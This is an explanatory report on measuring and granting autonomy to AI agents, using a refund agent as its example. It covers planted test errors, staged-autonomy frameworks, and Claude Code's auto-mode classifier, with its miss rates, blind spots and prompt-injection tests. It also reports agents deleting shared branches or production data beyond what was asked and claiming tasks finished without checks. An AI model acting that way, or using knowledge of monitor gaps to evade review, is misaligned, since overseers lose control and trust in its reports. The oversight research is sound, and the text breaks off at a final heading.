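Suppose that 1% of refunds are bad and that reviewers approve every good one. Reviewers who catch 20% of the bad refunds approve 99.8% of all refunds, and reviewers who catch 90% approve 99.1%. Out of 10,000 refunds, the first group lets 80 bad ones through and the second lets 10 through, but their approval rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points, which a manager could easily dismiss as noise.

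The approval rate can also stay the same while the situation gets much worse. The three cases below, each with 10,000 refunds, have the same approval rate.

| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Bad refunds | Stopped | Paid | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 99.4% |
| 3% | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 99.4% |

If the agent gets worse while its reviewers pay less attention, the two changes can offset each other and leave the approval rate steady even though losses are rising quickly.

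Reviewers also reject some good refunds, which makes the approval rate even harder to interpret. A low rate may look like diligence when most of the rejections are mistakes. If 1% of refunds are bad, a reviewer who catches 60% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones approves about 97.4% of all refunds. A reviewer who catches only 20% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2.4% of the good ones approves about the same share.

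Review times help a little in showing whether employees check the refunds they approve. An employee who approves a refund in one second hasn't looked at the photograph, so a run of one-second approvals is a good reason to investigate. But a one-minute approval doesn't prove that the employee looked, because they may have been answering the phone.

### Planted test cases

The retailer can keep measuring the catch rate after release by planting errors in the normal queue. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the item and shows the screener the result. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent of the efficiency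 of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Dangerous items are very rare in screening, just as wrong refunds are at the refund desk. This similarity matters most because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Planted test items make targets less rare and give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, so they can improve performance as well as measure it. The measured rate therefore applies only while the planting continues. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the retailer plants as many again, its reviewers see twice as many errors as before. If the retailer then stops planting to save money, the catch rate may fall, and nobody will be measuring it.

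Continuous measurement can also test rules about working conditions. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time to prevent a decline in performance, but that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A retailer with planted cases in every hour of a shift could find out how long its reviewers stay alert.

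With the catch rate, the retailer can also work out what is getting past its reviewers. Suppose they stop 60 wrong refunds out of 10,000, as in all three cases in the table, and catch 20% of the planted ones. The agent's error rate is then about

60 / (0.2 × 10,000) = 3%,

which means that around 240 wrong refunds went out. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The Friday audit can check the estimate. Auditing one in fifty approved refunds covers about 199 of them, and the auditor should find about five errors if 240 went out, but only about one if 40 did.

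Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable than results for the team. Suppose each of ten employees sees ten planted refunds in a month and has a true catch rate of 60%. Each employee has about a 17% chance of catching four or fewer, and there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the ten will. A manager who disciplines the lowest scorer will usually be punishing someone for bad luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling data until there are enough for statistical analysis. They also recommend using a large library of representative items and allowing for each item's difficulty, since its angle or the clutter around it can make it much harder to see.

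In the retailer's version, the payment program must recognise a planted refund and never pay it, even after an employee approves it, and the employee's screen must not show that it is planted. The retailer must regularly add examples from real errors to the library. Planted errors can't reveal when reviewers block good refunds, so the retailer needs a separate audit of rejections.

### How control of Claude Code shifted with experience

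People who supervise an agent can change how much control they have without anyone choosing a new mode. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and of agents that customers built on its models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for customers' agents it could analyse only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message), of which it sampled 998,481.

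By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Start of comparison | End of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
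| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |

The first row describes extreme cases. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model release, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the only cause. It suggests other possible causes, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February or because people returned from holiday projects to more restricted work.

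The other two rows suggest that experienced users move from being "in the loop", where they approve each step, to being "on the loop", where they let the agent work and step in when they want to change something. Anthropic sees this as a form of active monitoring, and argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

There is stronger evidence that the shift is happening than that it is safe. Interruptions don't show what share of harmful actions users catch, because nobody counted the ones they failed to interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic reports that its own staff's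 success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is encouraging, but an agent can succeed at a task and still do damage.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

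Customers' agents showed a similar pattern, with people having some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The researchers also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

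The study also covers only one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. Lawyers or doctors may find it harder to supervise an agent this way. The comparison by experience included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more inclined to use automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting rather than from growing trust.

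A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions, or about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. The study left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity, so it probably overstates how much control people have over the agent overall.

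Switching on automatic approval is a legitimate choice for an individual programmer, but for a company it may be a change that nobody with responsibility has approved. Suppose the company's risk assessment assumes that a programmer approves every command. If two in five sessions run on automatic approval, the assumption is false for those sessions, even though neither the company's policy nor the model has changed. The same would happen at the refund desk if employees found a "select all" box and began approving fifty refunds at once.

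The company should therefore log which approval settings people use and how often they approve in bulk, and compare this with the written mode. If the two differ, the company could ban the shortcut, but the habit may mean that the written mode requires more approvals than anyone can review properly. In that case, the company could allow automatic approval for a class of harmless commands, after testing it as it would any other promotion, and have the software enforce individual approval for the rest.

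## Granting more autonomy on evidence

After the refund agent has performed well for a few months, someone at the retailer will suggest letting it pay refunds above $100 without an employee's approval. The retailer then has to use evidence from the old mode to predict how the agent will behave under the new one.

### The usual sequence

Most proposals raise an agent's autonomy in stages, for one class of tasks at a time.

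| Stage | The refund agent | What the retailer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside a person | Decides each claim, but nobody sees its answer until the employee has decided | How often the two disagree |
| Suggesting | Recommends a refund, which an employee decides on and pays | How often employees follow the recommendation |
| Acting after approval | Prepares the payment and sends it after a click | How often employees reject or change it |
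| Acting under supervision | Pays after the ten-minute hold unless someone cancels | How often employees cancel, and whether they are in time |
| Acting with later audit | Pays at once, and someone checks a sample later | How many wrong refunds went out |

The unseen stage carries almost no risk and gives the cleanest comparison between the agent's answers and the employee's, because the employee decides without knowing the agent's answer. Once the agent makes suggestions, an employee who agrees with it may be deferring to it.

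When an employee and the agent disagree about a refund, either could be wrong, so someone needs to investigate the disputed claims. In the retailer's illustrative test before release, employees working alone made 225 mistakes on 5,000 refunds and the agent made 50. If they never made a mistake on the same claim, they would disagree on 275 claims, and the employee would be wrong on 225 of them. A retailer that counted every disagreement as the agent's error would put the agent's error rate at 5.5% instead of 1%.

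Published schemes often leave out the unseen stage. In a playbook from the software company GitLab, the agent first suggests actions, then acts with approval, and finally runs autonomously within guardrails while people handle exceptions. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages, from an assisted agent that only gives recommendations or analysis to "governed autonomy" within limits that people can audit. They illustrate their framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they haven't deployed it. Both proposals would base promotion on demonstrated performance, but neither gives a numerical threshold.

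### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an agent that learns how a particular professional works and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The paper gives an explicit formula for granting autonomy.

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observes and forms hypotheses, without producing any output | Works with other people while the agent observes |
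| L0, sandbox | Drafts outputs in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for execution | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carries out the skill under continuous monitoring | Intervenes only in exceptions |

To move from Pre-L0 to L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on how often people correct the agent. The software divides its outputs for a skill into windows of N consecutive outputs that don't overlap. For an output x, c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct it and 0 otherwise. The correction rate in a window W, which contains |W| outputs, is

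ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x).

The agent moves from level Lᵢ to the next level, Lᵢ₊₁, if and only if

C1 and C2 and (no scorer or Q1) and H_auth = 1.

| Condition | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), with k = 3 | People correct the agent less in the current window, Wₜ, than they did three windows earlier |
| C2 | ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr | The correction rate is no higher than a chosen maximum, τ_corr |
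| Q1 | Q(x) ≥ τ for at least a share p of outputs in Wₜ | Enough outputs reach the minimum score τ from an automatic quality scorer, Q |
| H_auth = 1 | A person has recorded an authorisation | The agent can't promote itself |

Q1 applies only if the organisation has a validated scorer.

Suppose the retailer uses windows of 200 refunds and sets τ_corr at 2%. Employees corrected 10 refunds in the first window (5%) and 3 in the fourth (1.5%), so the agent meets C1 and C2. It also meets Q1 if 96% of the refunds reach the minimum score and p is 95%. The agent still stays at its current level until a manager authorises the promotion, whereas the system demotes it automatically when quality falls.

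A perfect agent would never pass C1, because an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't need fewer now. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 1.5% would pass C1 by luck in about two windows out of five. C2 is the more useful condition, and the retailer could replace C1 with a rule that the correction rate must not be rising.

The larger problem is that the correction rate, like the approval rate, depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If the agent makes errors in 5% of refunds throughout but the share reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, the correction rate drops from 3% to 1% and the agent passes C1 and C2. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted errors for this reason, but their formula doesn't include the results. The retailer should also require that reviewers still catch planted errors at a rate above the pass mark.

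Weber and Taneja haven't tested the promotion rule, and their pilot promoted no agents. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each arrangement, with one language model writing the answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organised the professional's material into guidance on method and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the software switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot is modest evidence that the software can detect and repair a drop in measured quality, but it was too short to show whether human reviewers become less attentive over time.

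### Network repairs at Microsoft

A system that repairs faults in a large cloud network has had much more practical use. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), of Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes this production system, which has five levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent suggests an action for an engineer to take. At level 1, it acts after approval. At level 2, it acts alone and an engineer reviews the result. At level 3, it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement. At level 4, it can also refine its own procedures.

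To gain a level, the agent has to stay above a threshold on all of these measures for a minimum period:

- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without human intervention
- the average time to a verified resolution
- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong
- how often the system automatically undoes its actions
- how often people override its decisions

This record depends less on attentive reviewers than the Digital Apprentice's does. After a repair, a separate verification agent checks the device's health, compares its state with the expected state and watches for the fault to return. If the check fails, the system restores the earlier configuration. A router that still drops traffic counts against the agent that repaired it, even if no engineer noticed. The refund desk has no equivalent check, because a payment to a dishonest customer looks the same as a payment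 to an honest one.

Malik calls promotion automatic, whereas Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise each step. Automatic promotion avoids delay, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the measures suit the next level. Read literally, the measure of incidents resolved "without human intervention" doesn't suit levels 0 and 1 either, because an engineer takes part in every incident there. The company presumably counts something else at those levels, such as proposals that engineers accept unchanged. At level 4, an agent that rewrites its procedures is no longer quite the system whose results justified its promotion.

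According to Malik, the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention, and takes minutes where engineers took hours. It acted unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers, and it caused no critical incidents. These are the company's own figures, and Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents behind them. They suggest that staged autonomy can work where software can check and reverse each action. Malik doesn't compare the promotion rule with any other, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

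### Evidence gates for coding agents

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), employees at Intel, propose a third approach, in which an agent's promotion to greater autonomy depends on whether anyone checked its work. *Soei* describes software that records what coding agents do and treats an agent's report that it has finished as a claim that needs proof. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy, which an organisation would grant separately for each class of task.

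| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the person on work that came back unchecked |
| L2 | Finish work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a visible warning; few unchecked results; no passwords in the records |
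| L3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | A trace of every handover, and proof for at least 95% of completion claims on a set of reference tasks |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | A signed record of each file's origin, results checked against known answers, a log that auditors can replay, and automatic withdrawal of autonomy if results worsen |

Khan and Kumar K S ran the recording software on 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent, but they have not tried these gates. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent changed code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim. So only 42% of these completion claims had proof, and L3 would require 95%.

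An unchecked change may still be correct, and the developer may have tested some of the code outside the agent. The figures also come from a single person, so they can't be used to predict how other agents would do at the gates. They are still enough to show that an agent's claim to have finished is poor evidence for a promotion record.

The software isn't ready to operate its own gates, because it detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. An agent whose tests all failed could still count as having proved its work. Khan and Kumar K S put fixing this at the top of their list of improvements. Even a passed check has limited value, because a test can miss an important fault.

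### How many clean runs are enough

GitLab advises teams to set a success rate "over enough instances" before they widen an agent's autonomy. The arithmetic for "enough" is simple if the runs are independent. If an agent fails with probability f on each run, its chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

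(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

A single failure changes the result considerably.

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 runs | Runs needed for an upper bound of 1% |
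|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

A team that hoped for 300 clean runs but saw one failure therefore needs 173 more clean runs to support the same claim. It may be tempted to explain the failure away or restart the count. Restarting is legitimate if the team has changed the agent, but then the earlier successes no longer count either.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of runs, and the retailer will promote it after any month in which all 300 runs are clean. The agent has a 5% chance of passing in one month, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Rules that check window after window, including the Digital Apprentice's, have this weakness. The retailer can reduce it by counting every run since the last change to the agent, instead of waiting for a good month.

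The bound also assumes that auditors would have recognised every failure. If they notice only 60% of wrong refunds, 300 runs without a detected failure support an upper bound of about 1.7%, not 1%. The claims must also be independent. If they come in groups of ten, each about the same faulty product, 300 claims could amount to as few as 30 independent tests, which would support a bound of about 10%.

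Requiring a perfect record over more runs will also often delay a good agent. An agent that fails on average once in a thousand runs has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300. The delay may be acceptable for payments but wasteful for sorting emails.

### Rare and severe failures

A clean record provides very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose the agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger in one out of 10,000 refunds. It has a 97% chance of completing 300 refunds without doing so. At 600 refunds an hour, it would leak a customer's details about every 17 hours.

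It takes about three million runs without a failure to support a claim that a system fails at most once in a million runs. The agent could process that many refunds in seven months of continuous work, but checking them all at 120 an hour would take one employee more than twelve years of full-time work. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would need over 160 years just to collect that many cases.

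The same arithmetic limits what Malik's report of no critical incidents can show. If the system made 300 repairs on its own, the result is compatible with a rate as high as one critical incident per 100 repairs. If it made 300,000, the bound is one in 100,000. Without the number of repairs, nobody outside the company can tell which bound is closer to the correct one.

For severe failures, the retailer should therefore rely on limits that work regardless of the failure rate. If the payment program never gives the agent access to full bank details, the agent can't leak them. Malik's system similarly blocks repairs that could affect too many devices or services and sends them to engineers. Clean runs can help the retailer decide whether to stop requiring an employee's approval within limits like these, but they are a poor reason to remove the limits.

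### From a record to a permission

Even a long record may not apply to the work the agent will do once it has more autonomy. Claims after Christmas include more gifts, whose recipients have no order number, and customers may behave differently once they learn that nobody checks refunds below a certain amount. A record from the autumn covers neither change. The retailer can compare the mix of claims in the record with the mix it expects, test the agent on any missing types, and keep requiring human approval for those it can't test.

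Supervision can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent prepares 3,000 refunds above $100, and reviewers stop 30 wrong payments, so no wrong payment goes out. The agent's own error rate is at least 1%, but the 3/n rule would suggest a rate of at most 0.1% if we counted only the wrong payments that went out. Giving the agent more autonomy on that basis would remove the reviewers who caught its errors.

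The retailer should therefore count what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. A small trial gives better evidence. Before raising the approval limit from $100 to $150, the retailer could let the agent pay a randomly chosen tenth of the refunds in that range without approval, then investigate every refund it paid this way. If there are 3,000 such refunds, the trial would cover 300, and at an error rate of 1% the retailer would lose about $450. Software must choose the refunds, because employees would probably pick the ones that looked easy.

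A model update can make the record obsolete. Shajari describes three ways to respond. An organisation can restrict the agent to recommendations or approved actions until it passes new tests. It can keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, so a refund agent might still look up orders but no longer issue refunds. Or it can leave all permissions in place if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. Khan and Kumar K S suggest replaying the same tasks on the old and new versions, which would show differences before they affected any customer.

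Granting autonomy on evidence is harder when agents learn in use, because they change while they build up a record. In the Digital Apprentice, corrections first go into a memory that steers later answers, and the organisation may eventually use them to retrain the model. The software rejects a retrained model that scores worse on its quality measures, but when it accepts one, the promotion formula doesn't start a new record.

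Inferring reliability from past performance is weakest when the evidence comes from low-risk tasks and the new tasks are high-risk. An agent that handles refunds for $40 kettles well may handle refunds for antique furniture badly, and fraudsters have far more reason to work out how to get a $4,000 refund. The amount of evidence needed also rises with the stakes. A 1% error rate on $40 refunds costs an average of $0.40 per refund. To keep the average loss the same on $4,000 refunds, the agent would need an error rate of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 refunds without an error to support. A retailer that sees 500 such claims a year would need 60 years to collect that evidence.

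One remedy is to demand stricter tests for each increase in autonomy. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires each level of autonomy to have more test scenarios and a higher pass mark than the level below. This requirement is an assumption of the framework and doesn't determine how many scenarios are enough, but it does prevent a team from reusing the test for one level to justify a higher one. Simulated cases can supply some of the missing experience, though only of problems that someone thought to simulate.

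### Whether autonomy should keep growing

GitLab advises that once a step has met its threshold, teams should ask at regular reviews, "why hasn't autonomy widened here?" The team then has to justify keeping a person in the loop. GitLab's reason is that people who approve everything out of habit only appear to exercise control, and it considers a checkpoint where nobody really checks anything worse than no checkpoint.

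Granting more autonomy on evidence is a sensible way to remove approvals that remain only because nobody has reconsidered them. An employee who no longer approves $40 refunds has more time for difficult ones. GitLab describes a company whose engineers distrusted its first AI code review tool, which was noisy. The company tried other review tools with a few teams, expanded their use after they caught problems that people had missed, and later let an agent attempt fixes before a person validated the result. The account includes no error rates, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how safe each step was.

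GitLab's advice to track how often people accept the agent's output also conflicts with its own warning, because a reviewer who approves everything would provide the strongest case for giving the agent more autonomy. Asking whether to expand that autonomy is safe only if the threshold is based on audits or planted errors, and if "the harm would be too severe" is an acceptable answer at every review.

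Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a limit on autonomy that should hold however good an agent's record is. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They examined how an agent's benefits and risks across 14 values change as it gains more control. Greater autonomy can help or harm some values, such as efficiency, but they conclude that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as autonomy increases.

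Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, mainly because people can only write safeguards for actions they foresee. Developers who control which code an agent can run can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. But an agent that creates new code can open routes that nobody thought to block, and steps that are safe individually can combine into something harmful. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

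"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers two defences of full autonomy: that it could help people understand intelligence, and that highly capable AI could bring economic gains or help with problems such as climate change. The paper replies that even very capable AI should remain under some human control, and it finds no clear benefit from giving up that control entirely. It bases this judgement on a review of products and literature, and doesn't measure how quickly the risks grow with autonomy. The argument is strongest for severe failures, because a clean record is weak evidence that they won't happen.

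How much the argument rules out depends on the definition of "fully autonomous." Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels describes a fully autonomous agent as one whose model creates and runs new code, which would include many coding agents already in daily use. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" is narrower. It would exclude a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment and a refund agent that pays without approval but can't get around the payment program. On the narrower definition, Mitchell and colleagues could accept GitLab's last stage, because that agent still works inside guardrails. They would object if the team also loosened the guardrails after each successful review.

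Shajari argues that an agent's authority should expand or contract with the evidence that applies now, so an agent never earns autonomy for good. He calls authority a "reversible governance state". Under his proposal for continuous authorisation, a person or organisation first sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Software then works out how much authority within that limit the current evidence supports, and checks each consequential action against the result. Two organisations can reach different answers from the same evidence. If a trading model has had little testing, one might forbid all orders while the other allows practice trades that a person confirms.

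An agent's good record may not predict its future conduct, in part because conditions change. Shajari also argues that companies can trust employees with wide discretion partly because employees have professional duties and can lose their jobs or face legal penalties. An agent has no career to protect, so a good record gives less assurance about its future conduct than the same record would for an employee. The comparison is fair, although employees with good records also make mistakes, and companies withdraw their permissions too.

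Continuous authorisation requires much more record-keeping than an annual review. It can also restore authority without a new human decision, as long as the authority stays below the ceiling, whereas Weber and Taneja require a fresh authorisation each time. Automatic recovery seems reasonable after a brief outage of the courier's database, but less so after an unexplained run of bad refunds.

The calculation that adjusts authority needs as much scrutiny as the agent. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule that moves an agent among six levels according to a readiness score,

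g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R,

where T is trust, S is stability and R is risk, each between 0 and 1. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the highest possible risk scores 0.6. So does an agent with perfect stability, no risk and a trust score of 0.6. The rule can therefore give both the same level, because risk can never subtract more than 0.2. So far the rule has run only in simulation, on levels with no actual permissions attached.

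For most refunds, the retailer can regularly ask GitLab's question, whether approval is still worth requiring, and follow Shajari in making every promotion expire when the model, the claims or the reviewers change. For the $4,000 refunds, approval is still worth requiring because the retailer won't see enough of them to justify removing the employee.

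## Replacing human approval with an automated check in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more autonomy by letting another AI model approve most of the actions that users had approved before. It also tested the old and new modes on the same dangerous commands.

### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder). Users therefore couldn't start a long task and walk away, and some switched off the checks altogether. In March 2026 Anthropic offered a middle option called auto mode, in which a model called a classifier reviews actions before they run. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as a research preview for the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments.

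On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. It stayed optional on the Enterprise plan, the API and cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock to give administrators time to review the change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions including organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

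A small company on the Team plan that relied on programmers approving every command had one week to see the announcement and pin the old mode. The change gives agents much more autonomy if their users had been reading every prompt. But Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks off, and if those users accept auto mode, their agents lose some autonomy.

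In auto mode, a programmer who watches the session and can interrupt it is on the loop, and one who goes to bed is out of the loop. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes, which he could review before they entered the codebase. Overnight, however, only the classifier and Nuro's fixed rules could block a harmful command.

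### What the classifier judges

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without a classifier check. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of a project, so they can inspect and undo the edits. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier judges what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier blocks this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

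The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user can approve the action if it was harmless. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If there is nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. At launch, Claude Code ended the run at that point, which was more cautious.

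Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit, but Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove it. Compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent in this way. For a firm guarantee, users need a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode.

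### Published error rates

Anthropic published the first three results below for the launch version and the other two in August.

| Version or date | What the classifier reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Launch version, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
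| Launch version, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, 7% after |
| August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding study | Missed 11% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to daily work because the agent really attempted those actions while trying to help. But the sample has only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

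Vorwerck reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, contained a block, and Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the launch rate of 0.4% for false blocks, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to tell useful blocks from mistaken ones.

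Another August test can't show much about what auto mode added, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks even with permission checks off. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents by putting hostile instructions in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off.

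### The comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The classifier then judged the same commands.

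Anthropic gives the totals in the table and the two cells where the person and the classifier disagreed. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause of the drop. If the researchers did not choose at random when each person saw the command, the drop could also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were clicking quickly all along.

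This is a good test of human approval in most respects. Its main weakness is that a bad command couldn't damage the testers' own work. Developers would probably be more careful with their own code, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. It's hard to believe that people who click through prompts would improve that much.

The 89% figure is a less certain measure of the classifier than the large sample suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 prompts contained only ten different commands, the result would mostly reflect how the classifier handles those ten. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than an action that goes slightly beyond a vague request.

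The experiment supports the conclusion that auto mode is very likely to stop more obviously dangerous commands than an average user who clicks through prompts. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a specialist who reads every command before changing a live database. At launch, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

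A better catch rate also doesn't guarantee less harm overall. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier's 116. If auto mode led people to use agents more, and the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, about as many would get through as before.

Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs across all sessions. The comparison is also limited because an AI model graded the harm, and people may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

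### Anthropic's interest in the result

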